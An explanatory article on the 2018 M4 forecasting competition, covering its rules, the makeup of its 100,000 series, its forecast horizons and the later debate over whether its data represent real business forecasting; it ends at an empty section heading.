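# The M4 forecasting competition and its 100,000 time series as a test of short-horizon forecasting methods

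## What the M4 competition asked forecasters to do

The M4 competition was a public forecasting contest that ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018. The organisers collected 100,000 time series from business, economics, demography and other fields, withheld the last part of each one, and asked entrants to predict the withheld values. Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher at the University of Nicosia in Cyprus, led the contest. It was the fourth of the M competitions, which are named after him and began in the early 1980s. Researchers still use the M4 data as a standard test, so the meaning of a good score still depends on the 2018 rules.

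### The parts of a time series

A time series is a list of one quantity's values at regular intervals. A hotel that counted its guests every month from January 2006 to June 2017, for example, would have a series of 138 numbers. M4 entrants had to forecast the next 18 months of every monthly series, so the organisers would publish the hotel's first 120 numbers and withhold the last 18.

The history is the 120 published monthly values, from January 2006 to December 2015. The test period is the next 18 months, whose values the forecaster never sees. The forecast origin is December 2015, the last visible month, and the forecast horizon is 18 steps. The steps differ in difficulty because January 2016 is only one month after the last known value, while June 2017 is 18 months after it.

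Suppose too that the hotel fills up every August and is half empty every January. This pattern repeats every 12 months, so the seasonal cycle is 12 observations long and the history contains ten full cycles. A forecaster has to separate this seasonality from any slow growth or decline (the trend) and from one-off ups and downs (noise).

A point forecast is a single number for each month, such as 1,900 guests in August 2016. A 95% prediction interval is a range, such as 1,600 to 2,250, that should contain the outcome 95 times out of 100.

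### Families of method

A naive forecast repeats the last value. If a hotel had 800 guests in December 2015, the naive forecast is 800 for each of the next 18 months, including August. M4's reference forecast, Naive2, tests the history for seasonality, removes any seasonal pattern it finds, repeats the last adjusted value and then puts the pattern back.

Exponential smoothing keeps a running forecast and corrects it by part of the latest error. Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018), in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, describe the basic rule, which is more than 60 years old. If $f_t$ is the forecast for month $t$ and $y_t$ is what happened, then

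$$f_{t+1} = f_t + \alpha\,(y_t - f_t),$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a forecast of 1,000 and an outcome of 1,100, the next forecast is 1,030. Fuller versions keep separate running estimates of the level, the trend and the seasonal pattern.

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors, often after replacing the series with the changes between consecutive observations. Forecasters also call it the Box-Jenkins approach, after the two statisticians who worked out how to choose and fit such models.

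Neural networks pass a window of recent observations through layers of simple units, rather than starting from a fixed formula of this kind. Training adjusts the weights between the units to improve the forecasts. Smyl and colleagues point out that a network usually has too many weights to fit on one series. It has to learn from many series at once, and then its forecasts tend to be too alike.

Forecasters can also average the output of several methods, which gives a combination.

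### The earlier competitions

The dispute behind M4 goes back to 1979, when Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared a range of methods on 111 series and presented the results to the Royal Statistical Society in London. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that in that study Naive2 was on average 1.4% more accurate than Box-Jenkins (ARIMA) and simple exponential smoothing 2.61% more accurate. The margins were small, but the results upset people because ARIMA was then the most popular approach in statistical forecasting and needed a trained analyst, while Naive2 needs almost no expertise. According to Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, the statistician Chris Chatfield suggested that the problem was the analysts' skill.

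Makridakis responded by letting other people do the forecasting. The first M competition, published in 1982, had 1,001 series. Hyndman calls it the first true forecasting competition because anyone could submit forecasts, but *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) says it had seven participants, all of whom the organiser knew and had invited by telephone or post. The simple methods did well again, and combinations did better on average than the methods they combined.

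M2, published in 1993, was a live exercise with 29 series that allowed for human judgement. M3 followed in 2000 with 3,003 series. Its best performers included a method called Theta, which looked complicated on paper. According to Hyndman, it later turned out to be equivalent to averaging a straight-line regression with a form of exponential smoothing. The only entrant to use a neural network did rather badly. A follow-up contest in 2006 tested more than 60 algorithms on 111 of the monthly M3 series, and none beat the original M3 entrants. Hyndman attributes this to a lack of data, since the longest of these series had 126 observations, too few to fit a good network.

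M3 then served as the field's standard test for almost twenty years. Its test period had long been public, and Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) concede in *The M4 competition* that methods had come to overfit it and that researchers sometimes chose settings because they gave the desired accuracy on known outcomes.

Foresight's *M4 Competition* also gives a more personal reason for Makridakis to start a new contest. In 2017 the journal *Neural Networks* rejected, without sending it to referees, a paper in which he and two colleagues compared machine-learning methods with statistical ones. The editor wrote that newer machine-learning models had already beaten the statistical methods on the same benchmarks. Makridakis asked repeatedly which studies had shown this, got no answer, and set up M4 to test the claim. Because he had a stake in the result, there was good reason to want the data, forecasts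 and code made public, and M4 did this much better than its predecessors.

### What the organisers changed

Critics of the earlier contests complained mostly of too few series, too few frequencies (how often a series is recorded), no prediction intervals and poor reproducibility. Rob Hyndman, then editor-in-chief of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, raised several of these complaints again when he saw the first plans for M4.

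In *M4 Forecasting Competition*, Hyndman thought 100,000 series were surely enough to make any difference in accuracy between methods statistically significant. Makridakis and colleagues add that nobody could win a contest of that size by making random choices.

Hyndman pushed for M4 to include daily and hourly series because they can have several seasonal patterns at once. Electricity use, for example, varies with both the hour of the day and the day of the week. M and M3 had used yearly, quarterly and monthly data, apart from a small "other" group in M3, and he complained that M4 seemed about to do the same. The final collection includes weekly, daily and hourly series, though they make up only 5% of it.

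Hyndman and Makridakis disagreed about how entrants should report uncertainty. Hyndman wanted them to submit a full forecast distribution, for instance every percentile from 1 to 99. Makridakis replied the next day, in a note that Hyndman published as his second *M4 Forecasting Competition* post, that this would have excluded more than 95% of methods, including those based on exponential smoothing. Hyndman answered that exponential smoothing and neural networks can both produce prediction intervals. He was right, but the number of entrants who eventually sent intervals suggests that the worry about deterring entrants was also reasonable. They compromised, and *M4 Forecasting Competition update* (Hyndman, 2017) reports that the official guidelines made 95% prediction intervals optional and offered a prize for them.

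Reproducibility had been a concern since M3, because many of its algorithms were described in too little detail for anyone to rebuild them. Makridakis at first planned to accept an executable file instead of source code, because he thought someone hoping to use a method on the stock market would never share the code. By December 2017, the guidelines required most competitors to post their code publicly on GitHub.

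Sources differ on how many of the submitted methods the organisers managed to reproduce. Makridakis and Petropoulos write that almost half, including the top nine, were "fully replicated". A year later, Makridakis and colleagues write that the organisers "effectively reproduced" the vast majority. The two phrases may describe different standards, and the stricter count is safer to rely on.

### The task and the rules

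The International Institute of Forecasters' *Announcing the M4 Forecasting Competition*, dated 10 November 2017, names the Institute For the Future at the University of Nicosia as the organiser, with support from the Forecasting & Strategy Unit at the National Technical University of Athens.

For each series, entrants received the history, the frequency and a broad subject label, or domain, such as finance or industry. They did not know what the numbers measured or when the series began, and Smyl and colleagues describe the data of a series as "just a vector of numbers". For the hotel, entrants would have seen 120 monthly values and a label, with no way to tell that the eighth value was an August. The organisers withheld the dates on purpose because, as Makridakis and colleagues explain, timestamps might have leaked information about the real future values. An entrant who recognised a published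 economic series and knew its dates could look up the answer. Without dates, entrants also could not use their knowledge of holidays or recessions.

M4 required entrants to submit a point forecast for every future step of every series, from 6 steps for yearly data to 48 for hourly data, for a total of 1,277,717 forecasts. Entrants who added prediction intervals also had to submit a lower and an upper limit for each forecast. At that scale, entrants could not realistically examine each series and use judgement, so in practice M4 compared automatic procedures.

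The M4 competition had one round and no leaderboard. Kaggle, the best-known site for data-science contests, lets entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public table. Hyndman argued from his own research that this produces much better results because teams push one another, and he hoped the next competition would be closer to that format. The organisers had also discussed a contest with live data and several rounds, but Makridakis says they dropped the idea to keep the contest simple and open to people who could not work on it full-time.

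M4 entrants therefore had no feedback from the test period. To compare two methods, they had to hold out the end of the published histories and see which method predicted it better. This made the contest slower to learn from, but it also meant that nobody could tune a method by watching its official score. A single round also tests each series on only one stretch of time, which may be unusual. Makridakis and colleagues consider this problem most serious when the series in a collection are similar, and they rate M4's diversity as high.

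The organisers ranked point forecasts by OWA, which compares a method's errors with those of Naive2, and prediction intervals by MSIS, which penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. The prizes totalled €27,000. The University of Nicosia's *M4 conference* lists the final awards as €9,000, €4,000 and €2,000 for the three most accurate sets of point forecasts, €5,000 for the best intervals, €5,000 from Uber for the best student entry and €2,000 from Amazon for the best reproducible method. Older pages give other totals because sponsors joined after the launch, when the University of Nicosia had promised at least €20,000.

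Entries closed on 31 May 2018. The organisers announced the first results in June and released the test data on 4 July, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*. From that day, anyone could score a new method on M4 themselves, with the correct values already available.

### Who took part, and where the 61 comes from

The university's pages give different counts of participants, mostly because they were written at different times. University of Nicosia's *M4 Competition* (2018) reports teams from 37 countries on 2 February. An undated page from later in the contest, University of Nicosia's *Machine Learning vs. Statistical Methods A Key Focus*, reports over 200 teams from 42 countries. The final count of 248 individuals and teams from 48 countries appears in a press release of 19 June, the International Institute of Forecasters' *The M-Competitions and their far-reaching contributions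 to the Theory and Practice* (2018).

According to the same press release, only 50 of the 248 forecast all 100,000 series. The work was heavy. Makridakis and Petropoulos mention a participant who ran five home computers almost constantly for four and a half months and complained of the electricity bill. The organisers' code repository, *M4 methods*, has 49 valid submissions, and Petropoulos and Makridakis also use that number. The missing entry may have failed a later check. The figure to use for the results is 49, since 248 is only the number of people or teams that took an interest.

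The press release is also wrong, or at least loosely worded, about prediction intervals. It says that all 50 finishers submitted them, but the repository contains only 20 valid sets, so M4's evidence about uncertainty comes from fewer than half of the entries.

The title of the main results paper, by Makridakis, Evangelos Spiliotis and Vassilios Assimakopoulos, refers to "61 forecasting methods". These were the 49 submissions and twelve methods added by the organisers: ten benchmarks, which are well-known methods that a serious entry ought to beat, and two further standards of comparison. The twelve included naive, exponential smoothing and ARIMA methods, Theta, a combination and some plain neural networks. Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, who were also organisers, submitted a modified version of Theta that was not eligible for a prize.

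## What the 100,000 series contain

All 61 methods forecast the same 100,000 series, and the organisers gave each series one of six domains. Macro series concern whole economies and micro series the level of firms and products. Finance, industry and demographic mean roughly what one would expect, and "other" takes in the rest. An announcement that the University of Nicosia published in February 2018 gives the full breakdown:

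| Frequency | Demographic | Finance | Industry | Macro | Micro | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1,088 | 6,519 | 3,716 | 3,903 | 6,538 | 1,236 | 23,000 |
| Quarterly | 1,858 | 5,305 | 4,637 | 5,315 | 6,020 | 865 | 24,000 |
| Monthly | 5,728 | 10,987 | 10,017 | 10,016 | 10,975 | 277 | 48,000 |
| Weekly | 24 | 164 | 6 | 41 | 112 | 12 | 359 |
| Daily | 10 | 1,559 | 422 | 127 | 1,476 | 633 | 4,227 |
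| Hourly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 414 | 414 |
| Total | 8,708 | 24,534 | 18,798 | 19,402 | 25,121 | 3,437 | 100,000 |

Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of the collection, so they also dominate the overall score.

Some combinations of frequency and domain contain too few series to support any conclusion. Only 24 weekly and 10 daily series are demographic, and only six weekly series come from industry. All 414 hourly series are labeled "other", so entrants learned nothing about them from the label.

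Domain and frequency are also related. About two thirds of the demographic series are monthly, compared with 8% of the "other" series. A method may therefore do better on demographic data than on "other" because it handles monthly data well, and scores by domain alone are not enough to tell whether this is the reason.

### Wrong subject labels in later papers

Machine-learning researchers usually split M4 by frequency and treat the parts as six data sets. *DRAFTS* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses them to test a method for separating noise from useful patterns. The split is fine, but some recent papers also give each subset a single subject, labelling M4-Yearly "demographic", M4-Quarterly "finance", M4-Monthly "industry", M4-Weekly "macro", M4-Daily "micro" and M4-Hourly "other".

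These labels pair the alphabetical list of domains with the list of frequencies, most likely because somebody misread a table containing both. Only the hourly label is right. Demographic series make up under 5% of the yearly data, finance series 22% of the quarterly data and macro series 11% of the weekly data. The six labels are wrong for about 82% of the series. A good score on M4-Quarterly is therefore weak evidence of skill at financial forecasting.

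M4 has no marketing domain, although other papers call the whole collection marketing data. Some of the micro series may well record sales, but the 28,110 demographic and macro series are clearly not marketing data.

A file in the organisers' repository, *M4 methods*, lists the correct domain of every series, its frequency, its forecast horizon and the starting date that entrants were not allowed to see. *m4_data*, a teaching data set for the programming language R, contains six monthly M4 series from four domains: two demographic, two macro, one industry and one finance.

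### Where the series came from

*Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2021) describes M4 as a subset of ForeDeCk, the database of the Forecasting & Strategy Unit in Athens. According to *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020), ForeDeCk contains 900,000 series, and those for M4 were randomly selected on 28 December 2017, four days before the contest opened. The same paper says the series come mainly from economics, finance, demographics and industry, with some from tourism, trade, wages, real estate, transport, natural resources and the environment.

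The organisers almost certainly fixed the total for each frequency group first and then drew series at random within each group. A simple random draw would not have produced exactly 23,000 yearly, 24,000 quarterly and 48,000 monthly series, with exactly 5,000 at other frequencies. The mix of frequencies therefore reflects the organisers' choice and isn't evidence of how often data is recorded in the world.

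*Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) lists several other conditions that each series had to meet. It could not have missing values or be intermittent, meaning that it keeps dropping to zero, as sales of a rarely bought spare part do. It also needed more than three full seasonal cycles of data, though a weekly series needed only 80 observations, or about a year and a half.

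The Oxford econometricians Castle, Doornik and Hendry, who entered the contest and then studied its data, add in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (2019) that every observation in M4 is positive. Forecasters can therefore take logarithms and work with percentage growth.

Each of these conditions is reasonable when a program has to process 100,000 series without supervision, but together they remove many of the difficulties of forecasting in practice. The hotel from the earlier example, with its ten years of monthly guest numbers, would meet them, but a hotel that opened two years ago or lost a month of records would not.

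### How long the series are

Published tables of M4 disagree about the length of the series. Castle and colleagues give 13 observations as the minimum for yearly data, while Godahewa and colleagues give 19. Both figures are correct. The shortest yearly series has 13 observations in its history and 6 in its test period, and Godahewa and colleagues count the two together because their archive stores each series whole. The same difference runs through every frequency:

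| Frequency | Shortest history | Longest history | Test period | Shortest series in full | Longest series in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 13 | 835 | 6 | 19 | 841 |
| Quarterly | 16 | 866 | 8 | 24 | 874 |
| Monthly | 42 | 2,794 | 18 | 60 | 2,812 |
| Weekly | 80 | 2,597 | 13 | 93 | 2,610 |
| Daily | 93 | 9,919 | 14 | 107 | 9,933 |
| Hourly | 700 | 960 | 48 | 748 | 1,008 |

A table that lists 19 observations for the shortest yearly series includes the six held out for testing, so a forecaster has only 13 to work with. A model that needs 16 past values cannot run on these series unless the input is padded.

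The series vary widely in length, with monthly histories ranging from three and a half years to more than two centuries. The longest yearly history has 835 observations. If it is labelled correctly, it begins in the twelfth century, which seems implausible for a business series. In their forecasting method, Castle and colleagues ignore yearly, quarterly, monthly and weekly data more than 40 years old. When they simulated yearly series, they found that a longer history did not help because old shocks interfered with the forecasts.

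The hourly series have many observations but cover only 29 to 40 days. That is long enough to show the daily cycle many times and the weekly cycle four or five times, but far too short to show yearly patterns such as higher electricity use in winter. Entrants did not know whether the daily series had five or seven observations a week, because the files labelled them only as "daily".

### How the values behave

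Nobody can look at 100,000 graphs, so Castle and colleagues fitted the same small model to every series and studied the distribution of the results. The model was

$$\log y_t = \mu + \rho \log y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the value at time $t$, $\mu$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock. The coefficient $\rho$ measures persistence. If $\rho$ is 0.5, half of a shock is left after one step and about 6% after four, so the series keeps returning to its usual level. If $\rho$ is 1, the shock never fades.

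The estimates of $\rho$ cluster near 1 at all six frequencies. Most M4 series do not return to a fixed level, and the last observation is usually a better guide to future values than the historical average. This is partly why a forecast that repeats the last value is hard to beat. Castle and colleagues found it hardest to beat on the daily series, as they expected, because those data are largely financial.

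Growth rates are much better behaved than levels. Castle and colleagues describe most M4 series as having stable growth rates with occasional large shocks, and they tested this description on the yearly data by building an artificial version. With its parameters at their central values, the logarithm of an artificial series, $x_t$, follows

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + 0.03 + 0.06\,(\varepsilon_t + \delta_t).$$

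The series grows by about 3% a year, and ordinary shocks $\varepsilon_t$ move it up or down with a standard deviation of about 6%. The term $\delta_t$ is zero in 99 years out of 100. In the remaining year it is more than five times as large as an ordinary shock, enough to raise the value by 36% or cut it by 27%. In the full version, average growth and volatility can also differ from one series to the next.

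The artificial series closely match the real yearly data in the average and spread of growth rates and in the distribution of $\rho$. They also reproduce most of the extreme surprises, but M4 contains a few breaks far larger than the formula would ever produce.

If the formula is roughly right, large shocks limit what any method can achieve. At a rate of 1% a year, about one in four yearly series has at least one large shock in a 28-year history, the length Castle and colleagues treat as representative. About one in seventeen has a large shock during the six-year test period, which no method could have predicted.

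Seasonality is harder to pin down. The benchmark methods, including Naive2, decide whether a series is seasonal with the statistic

$$R = \frac{T\,r_S^2}{1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{S-1} r_j^2}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of observations, $S$ is the length of the seasonal cycle and $r_j$ is the series' correlation with itself $j$ steps earlier. The benchmarks treat the series as seasonal if $R$ is above about 2.71, the usual threshold at the 10% level.

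A smooth series also resembles itself 12 months earlier, so the test can report seasonality where there is none. For example, if 120 monthly values drift slowly upwards with no seasonal pattern, and their correlation falls evenly from 0.975 at one month to 0.70 at twelve months, then $R$ is about 3.5 and the test reports seasonality. The threshold is valid only for series with little correlation at shorter gaps, and the high values of $\rho$ show that M4 series do not meet this condition.

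Castle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on growth rates, which removes most of the drift, and it detected seasonality in fewer series. The drop was largest for daily data, which turned out not to have the five-day cycle they had tested for. The official benchmarks made no seasonal adjustment to daily data, so this error did not affect them. Castle and colleagues still describe M4's seasonality as strong. This probably means that fewer series are seasonal than the benchmark test suggests, but that the pattern is pronounced in those that are. When the test wrongly flags a series as seasonal, Naive2 removes a pattern that does not exist and then adds it back to the forecast, which probably makes Naive2 slightly easier to beat than it should be.

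### Does M4 represent real forecasting work?

In a reply that Hyndman published before the contest, Makridakis wrote that the purpose of M4 was to represent the real world as much as possible. Robert Fildes, a forecasting researcher at Lancaster University, quotes the organisers in *Learning from Forecasting Competitions* (Fildes, 2020) as later calling M3 and M4 "a good representation of the forecasting reality in the business world".

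The random draw makes M4 a fair sample of the eligible series in ForeDeCk, within the chosen frequencies, but it does not establish that ForeDeCk represents the series that forecasters work with.

*Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?* (Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues, 2020) sounds most like a test of representativeness. It compares collections of series by describing each series with a few numbers, such as the strength of its trend, the strength of its seasonality and its spectral entropy, which is high when a series is close to pure noise. Principal component analysis then condenses these numbers into two, so that each series can be plotted as a point, with similar series near each other. Two collections that cover the same area of the plot contain similar kinds of series.

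Spiliotis and colleagues conclude that many popular older benchmarks may deviate from reality, but they use M4 to represent reality. Their study can therefore show that an older collection differs from M4, but not that M4 resembles the real world, which they assume. Three of the four researchers had also organised M4. Fildes reports that M3 and M4 came out as similar to each other and different from other standard data sets. Someone who already doubted that M4 was representative could take this as evidence.

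*FFORMPP* (2019) places M4 on a map built from M1, M3 and a large set of simulated series. Nearly all of M4's yearly, quarterly and monthly series fall inside the area those series cover. M4's daily series cluster together because many of them are alike. Most of M4 therefore seems to consist of more series of familiar kinds.

The best-known objections come from two Google data scientists, Fry and Brundage (2019), in *The M4 forecasting competition*. They praise the contest but say its data differ from what they work with. Google mostly forecasts daily, hourly and even five-minute data, and they wondered why so many of the M4 series were monthly. Their series also belong to hierarchies, where sales of a product in each shop add up to its sales in the region, and the forecasts have to add up too. They nearly always have information besides the past values, such as the weather or what the product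 is. Many of their series have long runs of zeros, no visible pattern, or almost no history because the product is new.

M4 left out nearly all of this through its filters and anonymity. Godahewa and colleagues similarly note that archives like M4 contain mostly unrelated single series, whereas a retailer or an electricity company has thousands of related ones.

Fry and Brundage also compared M4 with 145,000 series of daily visits to Wikipedia pages, which Google had used in a 2017 Kaggle contest. The Wikipedia series had much higher spectral entropy and weaker seasonality, and most fell in a different part of the map. A neural network won that contest, and Fry and Brundage suggest that the difference in data helps explain why machine learning did better there than in M4. This is plausible, but Kaggle's entrants also had more information and a public leaderboard, which may also have contributed.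 Fry and Brundage admit that the Wikipedia series are not a representative mix either. The comparison shows that an important kind of forecasting lies largely outside M4, but not how common that kind is.

Bojer and Meldgaard extended the comparison to six Kaggle contests, four of them in retail. They also measured the seasonality of weekly and daily series, using cycles of 52 weeks and seven days respectively. Spiliotis and colleagues could not measure it in their map because they had followed M4's convention of giving these series a seasonal cycle of one observation.

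Most of the Kaggle data had higher entropy than M4. In four of the six contests, over 98% of the series were intermittent to some degree, and M4's rules would have excluded them. That percentage is probably somewhat inflated, because Bojer and Meldgaard filled missing dates with zeros, so a day when a restaurant was closed can look like a day without customers. They judge M4 less harshly than Google does. They think it covers a significant part of the map and a wider range of business tasks than the six Kaggle contests, but needs more noisy and intermittent series.

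In *On the M4.0 forecasting competition*, Nikolopoulos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020) criticize the lack of intermittent series more harshly. They say that spare parts make up 60% of any inventory and that forecasting contests have ignored such products for 40 years. They give no source for the 60%, and it surely can't hold for every warehouse. Still, the omission is real and matters to anyone who manages stock. Nikolopoulos and colleagues would also prefer fewer series with known names to more anonymous ones.

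To examine what happens to a company that relies on M4's results, Fildes compared how exponential smoothing performed on M4's 1,476 daily micro series and on 2,000 daily retail series. The average percentage error was 1.7% in M4 and 11.1% in the retail data. The gain over a simple seasonal forecast was 15% in M4 and around 27% in the retail data for forecasts one day ahead. He concludes that each organisation should run a contest on its own data and use M4 only to decide which methods to try.

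The advice is sound, but his example overstates the case for it. M4's daily series are its weakest part, and Fildes himself calls the integrity of their sources questionable. An error of 1.7% is also suspiciously low for daily figures from individual firms. The same comparison on monthly data, which make up nearly half of M4, might have given quite different results.

Bojer and Meldgaard report that the organisers accepted two of the main complaints, about the shortage of high-frequency series and the lack of outside information, and announced a new contest, M5, to address both. In their editorial on M4, Petropoulos and Makridakis question how any competition could be representative of reality and say that a perfect one will never exist. They compare competitions to laboratory experiments, which is a more modest and defensible claim than calling them a good representation of the business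 world. Fry later joined Makridakis and colleagues in proposing a forecasting "athlon", a set of contests with different kinds of challenge, because one contest can hardly cover them all.

Representativeness was also easier to test in M5, because its data came only from retail sales. Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021), a group that included M4's organisers, compared the M5 series with those of two other grocery retailers, one of them a Greek supermarket chain, and found only small differences. The claim made for M4 is harder to check because it covered business forecasting in general, and nobody has a list of all the forecasts that businesses make.

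## How far ahead the forecasts had to reach

The M4 organisers set one forecast horizon for each frequency. The table shows each horizon in calendar time and compares it with the shortest history at that frequency.

| Frequency | Steps | Calendar time | Shortest history | Horizon as a share of the shortest history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 | 6 years | 13 | 46% |
| Quarterly | 8 | 2 years | 16 | 50% |
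| Monthly | 18 | 18 months | 42 | 43% |
| Weekly | 13 | About 3 months | 80 | 16% |
| Daily | 14 | 2 weeks, or nearly 3 if the series skips weekends | 93 | 15% |
| Hourly | 48 | 2 days | 700 | 7% |

Monthly series make up 48% of the collection but 68% of the forecasts in a full entry, because each series needs 18. This gave them no extra weight in the score, since the organisers averaged the errors within each series first.

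### Where the six numbers came from

M4 kept the horizons M3 had used for yearly, quarterly and monthly data, which were 6, 8 and 18 steps (Castle and colleagues). Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos describe M4's aim as replicating and extending the earlier contests, and keeping the same horizons makes the results easier to compare.

M3 set no precedent for the weekly, daily and hourly horizons. The plans that Hyndman read in November 2017 did not include these frequencies, so the organisers probably chose the horizons of 13 weeks, 14 days and 48 hours in the last weeks before the contest opened. They most likely based them on the calendar, since they come to a quarter of a year, two weeks and two days.

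Makridakis and colleagues later wrote that a forecast's horizon should suit the decision it supports. Short horizons help with scheduling, medium ones with budgets and hiring, and long ones with strategy and capacity. M4's horizons roughly fit this pattern. An electricity company might use a two-day forecast to run its power stations and a six-year forecast to decide whether to build another. But their discussion does not explain the exact horizons for the three new frequencies, so the calendar explanation remains a guess.

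### What counts as a short horizon

A forecast horizon can be short in number of steps, in calendar time or relative to the length of the history. In M4 these measures often give different rankings. Yearly series have the fewest steps but the longest horizon in calendar time, and that horizon is nearly half as long as the shortest yearly history. The hourly horizon has the most steps, though it covers only two days and is 7% as long as the shortest hourly history.

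Suppose a company's yearly sales figures run from 1995 to 2007, the minimum of 13 observations. The forecaster has to predict sales from 2008 to 2013 without knowing that a financial crisis is coming. Few managers would call that a short-term forecast, even though it has only six steps.

The shares in the table are worst cases. The six-year horizon is 21% of a representative 28-year history and less than 1% of the longest yearly history. For the hotel, the 18-month horizon is 15% of the history.

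M4 is a short-horizon test mainly because its forecasts cover few time steps. Makridakis and colleagues say "short-term" usually means 1 to 24 hours ahead for hourly data and can mean one to three months ahead for monthly data. By that standard, only the first half of M4's hourly steps and the first 3 of its 18 monthly steps are short-term.

M4's horizons have few steps compared with the long-horizon tests common in machine learning, which usually ask for 96, 192, 336 or 720. A 96-step horizon would be longer than the shortest M4 history at every frequency except hourly, and a 720-step horizon would be longer than the shortest hourly history too. In monthly data, 96 steps is eight years. But many of the long-horizon tests use data recorded every hour or every 15 minutes. At 15-minute intervals, 96 steps is one day, half of M4's two-day horizon for hourly series.

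### One forecast origin per series

M4 scored each series from a single forecast origin. For example, entrants forecast a hotel's guest numbers from December 2015 but did not forecast them again from January or February 2016.

Makridakis and colleagues point out that a test on one day, week or month is not appropriate for electricity demand, because demand has several seasonal patterns. They also call M5's single forecast origin a drawback. The same objection applies to M4's hourly data, because the 48-hour test period covers only two days of the week. If a series' history ends on a Friday night, the test period is a weekend and contains no working days.

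To test how much the forecast origin mattered, Castle and colleagues withheld the last twelve observations of every yearly series and forecast one step ahead, then repeated this with eleven withheld, and so on down to one. Nearly all the methods remained more accurate than Naive2, but their ranking changed with the origin. The scores varied about as much in M4, with 23,000 yearly series, as in M3, with 645.

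This weakens Hyndman's argument that 100,000 series were surely enough to settle any difference between methods. Adding more series averages out random variation in individual series, but not the effect of a recession that hits thousands of them at once. When Castle and colleagues ran a similar test on 10,000 artificial series that were independent of each other, the results were much more stable. Shared events are therefore a plausible reason for the shifts in M4, although the artificial data are also simpler in other ways.

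On the yearly M3 data, starting the forecasts one year earlier reversed the ranking of two variants of Theta. Castle and colleagues compared Theta.log, which usually works with logarithms, and THIMA.log, a simplified version. On the original test period, Theta.log had an average percentage error of 16.00 and THIMA.log 16.10. When they dropped the last observation of every series and forecast six years from one year earlier, THIMA.log had the lower error, 15.61 against 15.91.

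Castle and colleagues' own M4 entry, Card, was affected by a similar shift. They had developed it by withholding the end of the published histories, which put the forecast origin six years earlier than in the contest. Card did worse than they expected on yearly data, with an error of 13.91%. THIMA.log alone would have scored 13.55%, and a version of Card that included it would have scored 13.50%. They had considered adding a forecast of this kind before the deadline and call their decision against it a mistake. They made these comparisons after the outcomes were public, so the better scores are weaker evidence than contest results.

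### What rolling origins would add

A rolling-origin test repeats the forecast from several successive origins and averages the results, so one unusual period matters less. It also requires more work from entrants, and Makridakis and colleagues report that contests with several rounds lose more participants. They suggest that entrants could instead submit code for the organisers to run from many origins.

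*Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues, 2026) uses rolling origins on M4. It reserves the last three horizons' worth of observations in each series, one for choosing settings and two for testing, and then moves the forecast origin forward one step at a time. For an hourly series this gives 48 test forecasts instead of one. Neighbouring forecasts share 47 of their 48 outcomes, so the 48 forecasts provide far less evidence than 48 independent tests would.

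Short series limit how many forecast origins a test can use. The shortest quarterly series has 24 observations, including its official test period, so three separate test periods of eight quarters would leave none for training. Three test periods would leave the shortest yearly series with one. M4's single origin at least leaves as much history as possible to forecast from.

Rolling origins also show how much a method revises its forecasts. The hotel's forecast for August might be 1,900 guests when made in December, 2,300 in January and 1,850 in February, which would make staffing hard to plan. M4 could not measure these revisions because it collected only one forecast for each date.

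Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *Forking-Sequences*, measured how forecasts for the same date were revised over time, using M4 and several older collections. Some revisions are useful, as when a grid operator learns of a coming heatwave and raises a forecast from 45 to 65 gigawatts, so one of their measures separates revisions that improve accuracy from those that do not. Averaging a neural network's forecasts for the same date from several origins made them 10% to 13% less volatile at the median, depending on the type of network, without making them less accurate.

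### How errors grow from the first step to the last

In the simple model that Castle and colleagues fitted to the M4 series, the typical size of the error $h$ steps ahead is

$$\text{SE}_h = \sigma\sqrt{1 + \rho^2 + \rho^4 + \dots + \rho^{2(h-1)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of a one-step shock and $\rho$ is again the persistence of the series. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the error never exceeds about $1.15\sigma$. If $\rho$ is 1, the error grows with the square root of $h$. It is then 2.4 times as large at step 6 as at step 1, and 4.2 times as large at step 18.

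Most M4 series have a $\rho$ near 1, so their errors should keep growing throughout the test period. The formula ignores the daily cycle in hourly data, so it probably exaggerates the growth there, giving a factor of 6.9 at step 48.

A trend makes later steps even harder to forecast for a method that ignores it. In Castle and colleagues' artificial yearly series, growth is 3% a year and ordinary shocks are 6%. Without the rare large shocks, a forecast that repeats the last value is off by about 5% on average after one year and about 20% after six. A forecast that uses the correct growth rate is also off by about 5% after one year, but only about 12% after six.

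Errors on the real yearly data increase similarly with the horizon. Castle and colleagues' one-step errors are mostly between 6.5% and 8.5%, depending on the method and the origin, while their best method's error averages 13.5% over all six steps. The error at the sixth step is probably well above that, since the average includes the easier early steps.

The number of steps ahead is a poor guide to difficulty when comparing series of different frequencies. The same method's error averages only 3.0% over 14 daily steps, because most daily series change little in two weeks.

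*'Horses for Courses' in demand forecasting* (2014) also found that accuracy for products that sell regularly falls as the horizon lengthens. The best method can change too. *Learning from Forecasting Competitions* points out that the results of earlier contests always depended on the horizon. The Card method, for example, has a final stage that treats its initial forecasts as real observations and fits a richer model to them. This stage improved the forecasts overall for most frequencies but made the earliest steps worse, so Castle and colleagues later reduced its effect on the first two steps.

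M4's official score averages over all forecast steps, so it doesn't show how accuracy differs between them. Makridakis and colleagues add that some users care instead about the total over several steps. If a shop orders stock for two months at once, a forecast that is 100 units too high in the first month and 100 too low in the second still gives the right order quantity.

### Networks that forecast at any horizon

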